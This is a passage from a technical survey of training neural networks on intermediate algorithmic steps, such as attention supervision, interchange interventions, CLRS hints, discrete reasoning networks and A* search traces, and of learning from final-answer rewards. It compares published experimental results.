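Suppose two networks read the 4 and the 9 with equal weights. One returns their sum, 13, and the other the larger number, 9. Both have an attention loss of 0.69, the lowest possible value. The output loss will distinguish them if it applies to this result directly and the training examples are varied enough. It won't if one of the two numbers is always zero in training, because the sum and the larger number are then the same. If the result is an intermediate one, the output loss depends on it only through all the later steps.

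Good attention on short inputs also doesn't determine where the network will look in longer ones. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained single attention heads to copy the symbol just before the last one in sequences of 8 to 16 symbols. One kind of head represented positions by their distance from each other, and the other learned a separate vector for each position. Both were perfect at the training lengths. On sequences of 48, the distance-based head was right 83% of the time and the other about 7%, where guessing would give 5%. The other head had no trained vectors for positions beyond the sixteenth. The distance-based head still gave the right position the most weight, but more positions now shared the rest, so the symbol it needed made up less of what it read.

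Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, come closer to pure attention supervision. They use cross-entropy to train a head that sees only positions to attend to an algorithm's target positions, then measure how often its largest weight is on the correct position in longer inputs. With a common distance-based encoding, the head is always correct when reading the previous symbol but never when copying the first half of a sequence into the second, because the distance to the target grows with the sequence. They prove that this failure applies to any distance-based head with a single preferred distance, so more labels at the training length would not fix it. The proof doesn't cover addition or sorting, where the correct position can depend on the input's contents.

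A different attention mechanism can help where labels can't. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses attention heads that discard irrelevant positions completely and count distance only among those that remain. After training on sequences of up to 50 symbols, the network copied 98% of sequences of 200 to 300 symbols without a mistake, while most of the standard alternatives copied none.

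### Do attention weights show what a network uses?

Supervising attention would help little if the attention weights didn't affect how the network reaches its answer. Researchers disagree about how much they affect it.

One reason for doubt is that translation networks often attend to words that a human aligner would not choose. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) gives an example where the attention for "will" and "come" strays from the corresponding source words. A second reason is that after the first layer, a position rarely contains information about only its own symbol. In the multiplication network, a large weight on b₂ could mean that the network was using information about a₁ stored at that position. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first symbol of the text, whatever it is.

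The evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change the attention weights and observe the output. Baherwani and colleagues took saved copies of Pythia, a family of language models, from just before and just after each model learned a simple task, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. They ran the earlier copy but replaced only the attention weights of 16 heads with those from the later copy. This recovered most of the later copy's performance. Some of the heads had learned to attend to the previous symbol, and others to the symbol to be copied. These clear patterns come from a selected set of heads, because the experimenters had excluded heads that shifted their attention towards the first symbol, many of which also had large effects. The models had at most 410 million parameters.

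These findings are compatible. The attention weights determine how much of each position's contents a head passes on, so changing them can change the answer. But we can't infer from the weights alone that a network multiplies a₁ by b₁, because they don't show what those contents are or what later layers do with them.

Supervising attention weights makes them harder to interpret, because training rewards the network for producing them whether or not it uses them to compute its answer. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) trains attention to match the words that people marked as relevant, so that the weights will look like a sensible explanation. A network with several attention heads could satisfy such a loss with one head and compute its answer with the others. If the expected pattern appears after training, the loss worked,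 but we need further evidence that the answer depends on that pattern.

### Swapping internal values

Interchange intervention training tests this dependence and rewards it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with a program C that has a named intermediate value V, and assign V to some part of the network N. They run both on one input, the source, and save the value of V and the numbers in the assigned part. They then run both on another input, the base, but overwrite V and the assigned part with what they saved. The loss compares the two outputs:

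L = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(C(b, with V from s), N(b, with the part for V from s)).

For example, a program might add two numbers and then add a third. On the base input 4, 9, 2, the intermediate value is 13 and the output is 15. On the source input 9, 1, 7, the intermediate value is 10. Swapping that 10 into the base run changes the program's output to 10 + 2 = 12, so the network must also output 12 after the same swap. If the assigned part of the network stores only the larger of the first two numbers, it contains 9 in both runs, and the output stays at 15. The output also stays at 15 if that part stores the correct sum but the network doesn't use it to compute the answer. An attention loss would not detect either fault, and a label on the stored value would detect only the first.

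Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the program. This is a much stronger condition than giving the right outputs, as their smallest example shows. A network receives two inputs, x and y, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and must output whether both are true. It computes 0.45x + 0.05y and 0.05x + 0.5y, and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1. This happens only when both inputs are true, so the network is right in all four cases. But if the first number is taken from the input (true, false), which gives 0.45, and the second from (false, true), which gives 0.5, the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". The program would have two true values after the same swap and output "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong like this, and one training update on a swap corrected them all.

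A larger experiment used four handwritten digits in a square. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three the network should return: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. Training left out certain digits in certain places. For instance, the network never saw a 2 at the top right. The test consisted of those missing combinations.

| Training | Correct in training | Correct in test |
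|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.1% | 0% |
| Answers and labels for all four digits | 99.6% | 0% |
| Answers, with extra examples made by swapping images | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Interchange intervention training and digit labels | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Interchange intervention training without swaps between places | 99.4% | 0.1% |

By themselves, labels on the intermediate values did not improve the test score. The last row suggests why the swaps helped so much. They could move the internal values for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, a combination missing from the training images. Swapping the images themselves had nearly the same effect, so most of the improvement probably comes from the new combinations. On another task, following commands in a grid, the method helped much less with action sequences of unfamiliar length, raising accuracy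 from 5.7% to 10.2%, or to 25.8% when the intermediate values were also labeled.

The experimenter also has to decide which part of the network should hold each value. Geiger and colleagues found that, for the four digits, each value had to be held in the area of an early layer directly above its image, and that later layers didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to diabetes patients, warns that this choice can affect the results.

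*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal structure that the network is to copy. Interchange intervention training requires more of the reference implementation than trace training does, because the program must be able to continue from an intermediate value it would never have reached on the given input. For example, no ordinary run on 4, 9, 2 produces an intermediate value of 10, so recorded traces don't contain the label for a run where 10 is swapped in.

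## Does a network trained on the steps actually run the algorithm?

With a correct reference implementation, the experimenter can generate as many correctly labeled steps as training needs, so this is where step supervision should be most likely to teach the intended algorithm. It can still fail in two ways. The network may stop reproducing the steps once it has to continue from its own output, or it may reproduce them but reach its answer by a different method. In the second case, predicting the steps is a side task, and correct steps are no evidence of how the network found the answer.

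### Two machines that make the same moves

In the reversal task from *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, labels for every move can still fit more than one algorithm. Reversing ten symbols takes 20 steps, ten to the right until the head reaches the end marker and ten back. The correct two-state machine makes exactly these moves, but so does a machine that uses a separate state to count each step to the right and turns back after ten, regardless of the symbol it sees.

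If no training sequence has more than ten symbols, both machines match every label, so both have the same loss. They first differ on a sequence of eleven symbols, where the counting machine turns back one symbol too soon.

Zaremba and colleagues tested which machine a controller had learned by giving it a sequence longer than any in training and comparing its internal state at each step with its state at every other step. If it had learned the two-state machine, the comparison should show two blocks of similar states, one for the way out and one for the way back. A controller without memory showed two clear blocks. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step, the blocks were only loosely visible, and they were fainter with 400 units than with 200. The LSTMs' choice of direction also became less certain as the sequence continued past the training length.

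The memoryless controller couldn't keep a count. Its inputs must have included the direction of travel, since the symbol under the head doesn't reveal it, but the correct procedure needs only those two inputs. Removing the memory won't work for every task, because addition needs a carry, and Zaremba and colleagues found no single controller that could learn all six of their tasks. The controller needs enough memory to run the intended algorithm, but with plenty of memory it can also run other algorithms.

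The labels in this experiment covered the controller's moves but not what it stored. NPI's labels also leave out what the controller stores, and Cai and colleagues fixed this by clearing the memory at every call.

### Hints and the accuracy of the answers

The hints in the CLRS benchmark describe the stored state itself, so they ought to leave less room for a substitute such as counting. They also contain information that the answers lack. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) points out that breadth-first search and depth-first search give the same output on any graph shaped like a tree. Breadth-first search visits the nearest nodes first, and depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another, but both end with each node pointing to its parent. The hints distinguish the two searches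 because they record the order of the visits.

But Mahdavi and colleagues found that hints mostly lowered accuracy. They trained three kinds of graph network on all 30 algorithms, with and without hints, and scored the answers on the benchmark's larger test problems. In the first (MPNN), every node receives messages from every other node. The second (PGN) sends them along a graph built from the inputs and hints, and the third (GAT) uses attention.

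| Network | Average score with hints | Average score without hints | Algorithms on which hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.0% | 60.0% | 8 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3% | 57.0% | 10 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7% | 49.5% | 14 of 30 |

These scores measure the answers, not how closely the networks followed the hints. Some failures also come from the way the benchmark encodes its inputs. It gives node i of n the position (i − 1)/n, so the positions of 16 nodes run from 0 almost to 1. A network that answered perfectly for depth-first search on 16 nodes failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, where those nodes have positions below 0.25. That network was trained without hints, but networks trained with hints receive the same positions.

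Sorting allows a more direct check, because the last hint is the answer. In the insertion-sort trace for [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the final row of pointers describes the sorted list, so a network that ran the algorithm could return its last hint unchanged. But the standard network has a separate decoder for the output, and the loss doesn't require that output to match the last hint.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) tested whether a network trained on the steps of insertion sort, called hints, actually runs the algorithm. After every step on lists of 64 elements, they measured what share of the network's predicted pointers already matched its final output. The pointers in the hints were only weakly related to the output, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that the network may learn the hint sequence as a separate task. Still,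 the hint-trained network settled its pointers in a partly sequential order, while a network trained without hints had almost all of its final pointers after the first few steps.

The benchmark's format makes a shortcut easy here. The output for each number is a pointer to its predecessor, the largest number smaller than it. In [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], for example, the 4 points to the 3. A node that receives messages from all the others and can take a maximum could in principle find its predecessor in one round, without any insertions. It would have to distinguish numbers that are close together, so it would probably fail on longer lists, like the one-layer transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues.

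### Using hints to pair inputs

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, agree that predicting hints has done little to improve networks' answers, though it helps them follow the trace better. They think the likely reason is that newer networks receive the original input again at every step, so they don't need their own hints to solve the problem.

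Their method, Hint-ReLIC, still uses hints, but no longer as targets to predict. It relies on the fact that each step of an algorithm depends on only a small part of the current state. For example, bubble sort's first step on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] is to compare 2 with 1 and swap them, but on [2, 5, 1, 3] it compares 2 with 5. Training therefore pairs each input with a larger one on which the current step should be the same, and rewards the network for representing that step the same way in both.

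Take a depth-first search that is about to make node 2 the parent of node 4. The search prefers nodes with low numbers, so adding nodes with higher numbers won't affect this step. Let G be the original graph, G′ the enlarged one, and f(G; 4, u) the list of numbers that the network computes for the possibility that u is the parent of 4. The main part of the loss is then

−log [ exp φ(f(G; 4, 2), f(G′; 4, 2)) / Σ_{u≠2} exp φ(f(G; 4, 2), f(G′; 4, u)) ],

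where φ measures how similar two such lists are. The loss is low when the true parent has similar representations in both graphs and the other candidates look different from it. A second term penalizes differences between the resulting probabilities. Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if the representation is unaffected by the irrelevant part of the input on this matching task, it is also unaffected when the network predicts the algorithm's next step.

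They compared three ways of training the same architecture on 17 of the benchmark's algorithms, again testing on larger problems than those used in training. The averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

| Algorithm | Hints as targets | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| Shortest routes between all pairs (Floyd–Warshall) | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% |
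| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 93.0% |

The middle columns confirm the result of Mahdavi and colleagues with a stronger network. Ignoring the hints scored better than predicting them on 12 of the 17 algorithms, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Hint-ReLIC did better than both on most tasks, but not on binary search or breadth-first search.

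Bevilacqua and colleagues also made a simpler change, which was to give the network each pointer in reverse, so that each node has a record of which nodes point to it. This change alone raised the heapsort score from 32.1% to 49.1%. The rest of the improvement, to 95.2%, came with the new loss.

So traces can help a network generalise when they determine which differences between inputs it should ignore. But the experiment measured answers, and a better answer on a longer list doesn't prove that the network inserted the numbers one by one. A later method by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova scored even higher on sorting without any hints. Hint-ReLIC also never runs the reference on the enlarged inputs, but someone has to know the algorithm in enough detail to tell which additions leave a given step unchanged.

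### Lists that were sorted too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos checked whether the network was taking a shortcut. They trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort and gave it 64 lists of 16 numbers. After every step, they applied the decoder that normally produces the answer at the end.

Five of the lists decoded as sorted after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10. The reference implementation sorted five lists by step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. It rarely finishes before step 15, because the list is in order before the last insertion only if the last number is the largest, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

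The network's predictions for a representative hint were inaccurate at every step. During training the output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly changed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour. The network was using its internal numbers to prepare the final answer, while the hint labels described a list with only a few numbers in place.

This is good evidence that the network wasn't running insertion sort, but it doesn't show which algorithm, if any, the network was running. The output decoder had never been trained on intermediate steps, and an early success shows only that the information was there to decode. The training run also lasted only 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the standard set-up of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Their hint-trained network showed some sequential order, so longer training may bring the network closer to the trace. The early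 decoding result also covers only one algorithm, for which the shortcut is unusually easy.

### Networks that can only store a state

A more drastic remedy is to leave the network no room to store anything else. Zaremba and colleagues had already suggested making the controller's state discrete as one possible way to stop their controllers from counting. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) built discrete states into a graph network.

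After each step, their network replaces the numbers at every node and edge with one of a fixed set of states, such as "visited" or "not visited" for a node. The next step starts from these states. This rounding removes small errors before they can accumulate, and the fixed states leave no room to store a half-finished answer. Each attention head at a node reads from exactly one neighbour, so the extra nodes in a larger graph can't dilute what it reads.

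Rounding would destroy inputs such as the length of a road, so the network stores these numbers separately. They can influence a step only by breaking ties between neighbours that the states rank equally. The states in turn determine whether the network keeps a number, adds one to it or passes it along an edge. This is enough to compute distances in a shortest-route search, since each distance is a sum of road lengths.

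The training labels were the states and numbers from the reference trace. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 1,600. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report perfect test scores, even for one network trained on all their algorithms together. They also say the design makes it possible to prove the learned algorithm correct. As with recursive NPI, the proof is feasible because only finitely many combinations of state and message can arise in a step. In the tests, the reference trace still supplied the number of steps.

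Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the method to insertion sort. They place the numbers in a row, and each position can exchange messages only with its neighbours. One position has the role j, which marks where the current insertion started. The role k follows the number being inserted as it moves left, and i belongs to the position just before k. A fourth role marks the next j. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 has to move two places to the left:

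| Step | List | i | k | j | Next j | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 5th | 6 > 3 | Swap |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 4 > 3 | Swap |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 5th | 2 < 3 | No swap, insertion ends |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4th | 5th | 5th | None | 6 < 7 | No swap, list is sorted |

A position can have one of the four roles, both j and k at the start of an insertion, or no role, which makes six possible states. The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours and has to learn when to swap and how the roles move.

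Step 3 is difficult because the fifth position has to take over as j, but the comparison that ended the insertion took place at the other end of the list. The network therefore has an extra node that collects information from all positions and sends each of them a summary. Its label is whether the current insertion continues or ends. The other labels are the correct state of each position and the correct list after each step.

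This network trained on lists of 16 numbers with teacher forcing, then ran with each output as its next input. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and every state matched the reference. Another sorting method would also have sorted the lists but would not have reproduced these states, so the network did run insertion sort, at least on these test lists.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then repeated the training without the label on the additional node. The node still received all the comparisons, and the network still had labels for every state and every number. It sorted 0% of the lists at all three lengths, including the training length. The remaining labels implied the missing fact, since the next j becomes j exactly when an insertion ends, but the network didn't learn it from them.

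The success at length 128 therefore depended on the discrete states and on an experimenter who knew which fact the network would fail to find by itself, and who had also supplied the row, the comparisons and the list of roles. The method has worked for one sorting algorithm so far, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos say another algorithm would need its own graph, states and global signals.

### Transformers and search traces

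Another test uses transformers that write out their steps, which a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training text contained a maze, a trace of the search algorithm A\*, and the path it found.

A\* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell n it calculates

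f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It takes the cell with the lowest f off the list, closes it and adds its free neighbours, then repeats this until it closes the goal. The trace records each cell that A\* adds or closes, together with its two costs.

The checking program repeats each operation in a written trace. It rejects the trace if, for example, the trace enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the transformer finally gives. The program doesn't test for optimality, so a valid trace may differ from the one A\* would have produced.

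One transformer, trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid search trace. A second transformer, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, found a correct path in 56.2% of such mazes, and 81.1% of those paths followed a valid trace. Nearly a fifth of its correct paths therefore followed an invalid trace. Some outputs also had a valid trace but a path other than the one it led to, including about 8% of the first transformer's outputs across all the test mazes.

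Results on harder mazes suggest that the transformer was not running the search, despite its high validity on familiar mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another transformer on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the units of text a transformer reads and writes) and tested it on shorter and longer ones.

| Length of the A\* trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
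| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A\* solves all of these mazes, as well as open grids with no maze in them. But a transformer trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path on only five of 100 open grids. It often kept writing search steps until it ran out of space.

### Training on the wrong traces

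In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze with its correct path but shuffled the A\* search traces, so that each training example contained a correct trace from some other maze, with a different start and goal. If the transformer learns by following the search, it should perform badly after training on these examples.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
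|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The transformers trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but they found more correct paths in nearly every comparison. The advantage on random walls persisted when the experimenters retrained with different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%) and when they shuffled the traces differently.

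In mixtures of the two kinds of trace, accuracy first fell as the share of shuffled traces increased, then recovered until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness. *Position* (2025), another paper from the same group, also suggests that the transformer may just need a consistent pattern to fit. This leaves unexplained how writing an irrelevant search helps a transformer find a path.

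Even without an explanation, the experiment shows that a gain in accuracy from adding correct traces isn't enough evidence that a transformer has learned to search. Correct traces raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 10.0% to 79.9%, but irrelevant traces raised it to 83.3%. The experiment doesn't show that a transformer trained on correct traces ignores them, since two transformers can reach similar scores in different ways. Finding out whether a path depends on the search before it takes a test that alters the search, like the swaps of Geiger and colleagues.

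Further training on answers can weaken the connection between a network's trace and its answer, though it doesn't always. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their transformers with a reward for correct paths only. On random walls, the accuracy of the transformer trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, its accuracy rose to 89.6% and that share stayed at about 98%.

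The results differed in a larger model pretrained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the search written in sentences.

| Traces in fine-tuning | Same kind of maze | Long-corridor mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
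| Shuffled | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Here the shuffled traces were worse than correct ones on every kind of maze and gave no real advantage over having no traces, so it is hard to accept Valmeekam and colleagues' description of these results as largely consistent with the others. The other two models missed a fifth of the long-corridor mazes, which were absent from the training set. The model with correct traces solved almost all of those, and all of its correct paths followed valid traces, so the written search probably did contribute to the answer. This benefit didn't carry over to the caves, where only a third of the correct paths followed a valid trace and the model with no traces did best. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which complicates any comparison with the smaller transformers.

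### When the labels determine the computation

The steps seem to become a side task mainly when the network can get from the input to the answer without going through the labelled steps. An LSTM can store a count in its memory. The standard CLRS network receives the whole problem again at every step, carries its own unlabelled numbers forward, and has a separate decoder for the output. A transformer writing a path can attend directly to the maze as well as to its search. A loss on the steps doesn't prevent any of this, and training will tend to favour whichever way of computing the answer is easiest. For a graph network, finding the largest smaller number for each item in a list is easier than doing 15 insertions in a row, so it isn't surprising that the network doesn't rely on the insertions for its answer.

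The discrete networks have no such route. In the insertion sort network, the list that the steps rearrange is also the final answer, and only that list and a set of labelled states pass from one step to the next. A wrong step puts a number in the wrong place, and no separate decoder can correct it. Recursive NPI is similar, because clearing the memory makes each call depend on the program's current observations.

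Closing the other routes isn't enough if the labels leave out something a step needs, as the missing end-of-insertion signal showed. The training inputs also have to exercise the relevant steps, as the counting program for parity showed in Shaw and colleagues' experiments.

A network that can bypass the steps doesn't necessarily do so. The fine-tuned Qwen model could have answered without using its search, but apparently didn't on the long-corridor mazes. Hint-ReLIC improved generalisation without restricting what the network could store. When the design doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the steps, the experimenter has to test whether it does.

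When a network's design ensures that it runs the algorithm, most of the algorithm is in place before training begins. For insertion sort, the experimenters chose the roles, provided the comparisons and identified the signal that ends each insertion. The network had to learn when to swap two neighbours and which role each position takes next. A programmer who knew enough to set up the task this way could have written those rules by hand.

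## What can be done when only the final result can be checked?

Without a working program, nobody can write down the correct steps in advance. A trainer with a result checker can still train the network end to end by rewarding every attempt that ends in a right answer. But it is hard to work out which of the many steps in an attempt deserve the reward. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

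In the earlier example of adding 47 and 85, a controller that drops the carry in step 2 still writes the 2 correctly. The first visible mistake comes in step 4, where it writes 2 instead of 3. The checker rejects the final answer, 122, but doesn't locate the error. If training then discourages all five steps equally, it discourages four that were right given the controller's state at the time.

Early in training, hardly any attempt earns a reward. A controller that picks one of the five moves at random at each step follows the path in the table once in 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts on average, and it must also write the right digits. A few other paths work too, but with 100-digit numbers and about 200 steps, random attempts will almost never succeed.

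### Learning the value of each move

Zaremba and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard way of passing a reward back to the steps that led to it. The controller estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, training adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

R is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ can make later rewards count for less. Moving down from the 7 to the 5 earns no reward by itself. But once writing the 2 has earned a reward, the state at the bottom of the column has a higher value, and later updates use it to raise the value of the downward move.

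Zaremba and colleagues made three changes to this standard method:

- They divided Q by the number of digits still to write. A perfect controller earns ten more rewards with ten digits left and two with two left, so the original Q depends on the length of the input. After the division, the right action has a value near 1 everywhere.
- They added up the rewards the controller actually received over a run of steps, instead of relying on its own estimate after a single step. This is a form of Watkins's Q(λ). A run ends when the controller tries a random action, which it did on 5% of steps, so runs lasted about 20 steps on average.
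- They penalized the controller when its values for all actions in a state didn't add up to 1, which pushes down the values of wrong actions. This helped only after the controller could already solve short examples.

The table gives the share of ten training runs in which the controller answered all 50 test problems correctly. Each column adds one change to the column before it, and the last applies all three to longer inputs.

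| Task | Standard, 100 digits | Divided Q | Longer runs | Penalty | All three, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal, controller without memory | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Adding two numbers | 70% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers, easier examples first | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplying by one digit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

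For three-number addition, the order of the examples mattered more than the changes to Q-learning. Runs succeeded only when training began with sums that had many zeros and no carries. Multiplication probably failed at 1,000 digits because of the controller, not the rewards, since accuracy fell in much the same way when the experimenters supplied the correct moves.

These controllers received more feedback than whether the final answer was correct. They learned which symbol to write by backpropagation from the correct digits, and only the moves were learned from rewards. The rewards were given for single digits and stopped at the first mistake, which also narrowed down where the error was. Dividing Q requires the number of remaining digits, which Zaremba and colleagues call a weak form of supervision. A checker for factoring provides none of this information, since it can't confirm the first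 digit of a factor separately.

Frequent rewards don't help if wrong steps can earn them. In base 2, a controller that moves to the wrong place still has a good chance of writing the right digit and earning the reward. The median training time for addition was 21 minutes in base 10 and 250 minutes in base 2, which was apparently the time limit.

### A test for every subprogram

Another way to narrow down where an error occurred is to check parts of the computation. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) does this for NPI with a system called AlphaNPI, which receives a list of subprograms and a test for each, but no traces. The reward is 1 if a subprogram's test succeeds when the subprogram stops, and 0 otherwise.

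For bubble sort, the basic actions move two pointers and swap numbers. AlphaNPI first learns small subprograms such as COMPSWAP, which swaps two neighbours if they are in the wrong order. It then learns BUBBLE, which makes one pass through the list, and RESET, which returns the pointers to the start. Finally, it learns to sort by alternating BUBBLE and RESET. Sorting n numbers would take about 5n² basic actions but only 2n calls to these subprograms, so seven numbers would require 14 correct choices instead of about 245.

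AlphaNPI finds these choices by tree search, a method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Before each step, it simulates many possible continuations. The network proposes steps and estimates the chance of success, and the search spends more simulations on the promising ones. The share of simulations that went to each action, π*, then becomes the label for the network's own probabilities π:

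L = −Σₐ π*(a) log π(a) + (V − r)²,

where V is the network's estimate of the reward and r the reward it received. The first term is the loss from trace training, with a search result in place of the recorded step. If a subprogram fails its test, AlphaNPI discards the whole attempt, because the program that called it may have chosen correctly.

AlphaNPI trained on lists of up to seven numbers, or up to four in a recursive version.

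| List length | With a loop | Recursive | Recursive, network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 60 | 95% | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 40% | 100% | 10% |

This matches the sorting results of networks trained on traces, but only if the search also runs after training. The last column shows that the network alone had not fully learned the algorithm. Without subprograms, AlphaNPI sorted 42% of lists of four numbers and 1% of lists of six, even with search.

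The tests replace the traces, but somebody still has to know the outline of bubble sort to write them. To test BUBBLE, for example, a person has to know that a single pass is useful and how to recognise its result. Pierrot and colleagues also specified when each subprogram may start and which others it may call, and the network's input included whether the list was already sorted. Nobody knows a set of subprograms that would factor a 600-digit number in reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so there are no intermediate results to test for that problem.

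### Inputs that any suitable algorithm treats alike

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used weaker knowledge, a property shared by every algorithm they would accept. Any sorting algorithm that only compares numbers takes the same steps on [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] and [90, 12, 41, 40, 3], because the two lists have the same relative order. We can therefore train the network to represent both lists alike without specifying whether it should use insertion sort or heapsort.

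Let X and X′ be two such lists, and fₜ(X, i) the numbers that the network holds for item i after step t. The additional loss for each item is

−log [ exp φ(fₜ(X, i), fₜ(X′, i)) / Σⱼ exp φ(fₜ(X, i), fₜ(X′, j)) ],

where φ measures similarity. As in Hint-ReLIC, the loss rewards matching representations, here for the 4 in the first list and the 41 in the second. But the trainer only needs inputs that leave the whole computation unchanged, and doesn't have to know what each step depends on.

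Before adding this loss, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova improved the network itself. It still decoded a state and read it back in, but they didn't label that state. They also removed the position numbers, since the sorted order doesn't depend on them. On lists of 64, these changes raised the share of correct pointers from between 68.5% and 81.3% to 90.7%, and the new loss raised it to 98.7%. The best share for sorting with Hint-ReLIC was 95.2%. If errors were independent, a network that gets 98.7% of pointers right would get all 64 right on only about 43% of lists, though errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure.

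The same loss made almost no difference to finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, where the order of the weights also determines the answer. The order of the lengths isn't enough to determine the shortest route. If a direct road has length 3 and a detour consists of roads of length 1 and 2.5, the direct road is shorter. Changing the 2.5 to 1.5 makes the detour shorter but leaves the three lengths in the same order.

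This method also needs correct answers, not just a checker. For some tasks, the trainer can get them without a solving algorithm by starting from the answer and building the problem from it, such as by shuffling a sorted list or multiplying two prime numbers. Multiplying primes would supply labelled factoring problems of any size, but the network would still lack a property to guide its steps, as relative order does in sorting.

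### Rewards for graph problems

More recent work applies reinforcement learning, the general name for trial-and-error learning from rewards, to the graph tasks of the CLRS benchmark. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, built a system called GNARL in which the network picks a node at each step and a fixed rule updates the state. If J(s) measures the quality of state s, the reward for a step is

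R = J(s′) − J(s).

Each step receives its own reward, and the rewards add up to the quality of the final state minus that of the starting state, so the best overall strategy doesn't change.

Rewarding partial progress made a large difference for breadth-first search. With a single reward at the end for a correct solution, one of five training runs reached 100% and the other four stayed at 0%. With a reward for each node whose distance from the start became correct, the network solved every test problem, but computing that reward requires the correct distances. On a harder shortest-route task, no run exceeded 40% with any reward. Schutz and colleagues recommend training on the steps of a known algorithm where one exists.

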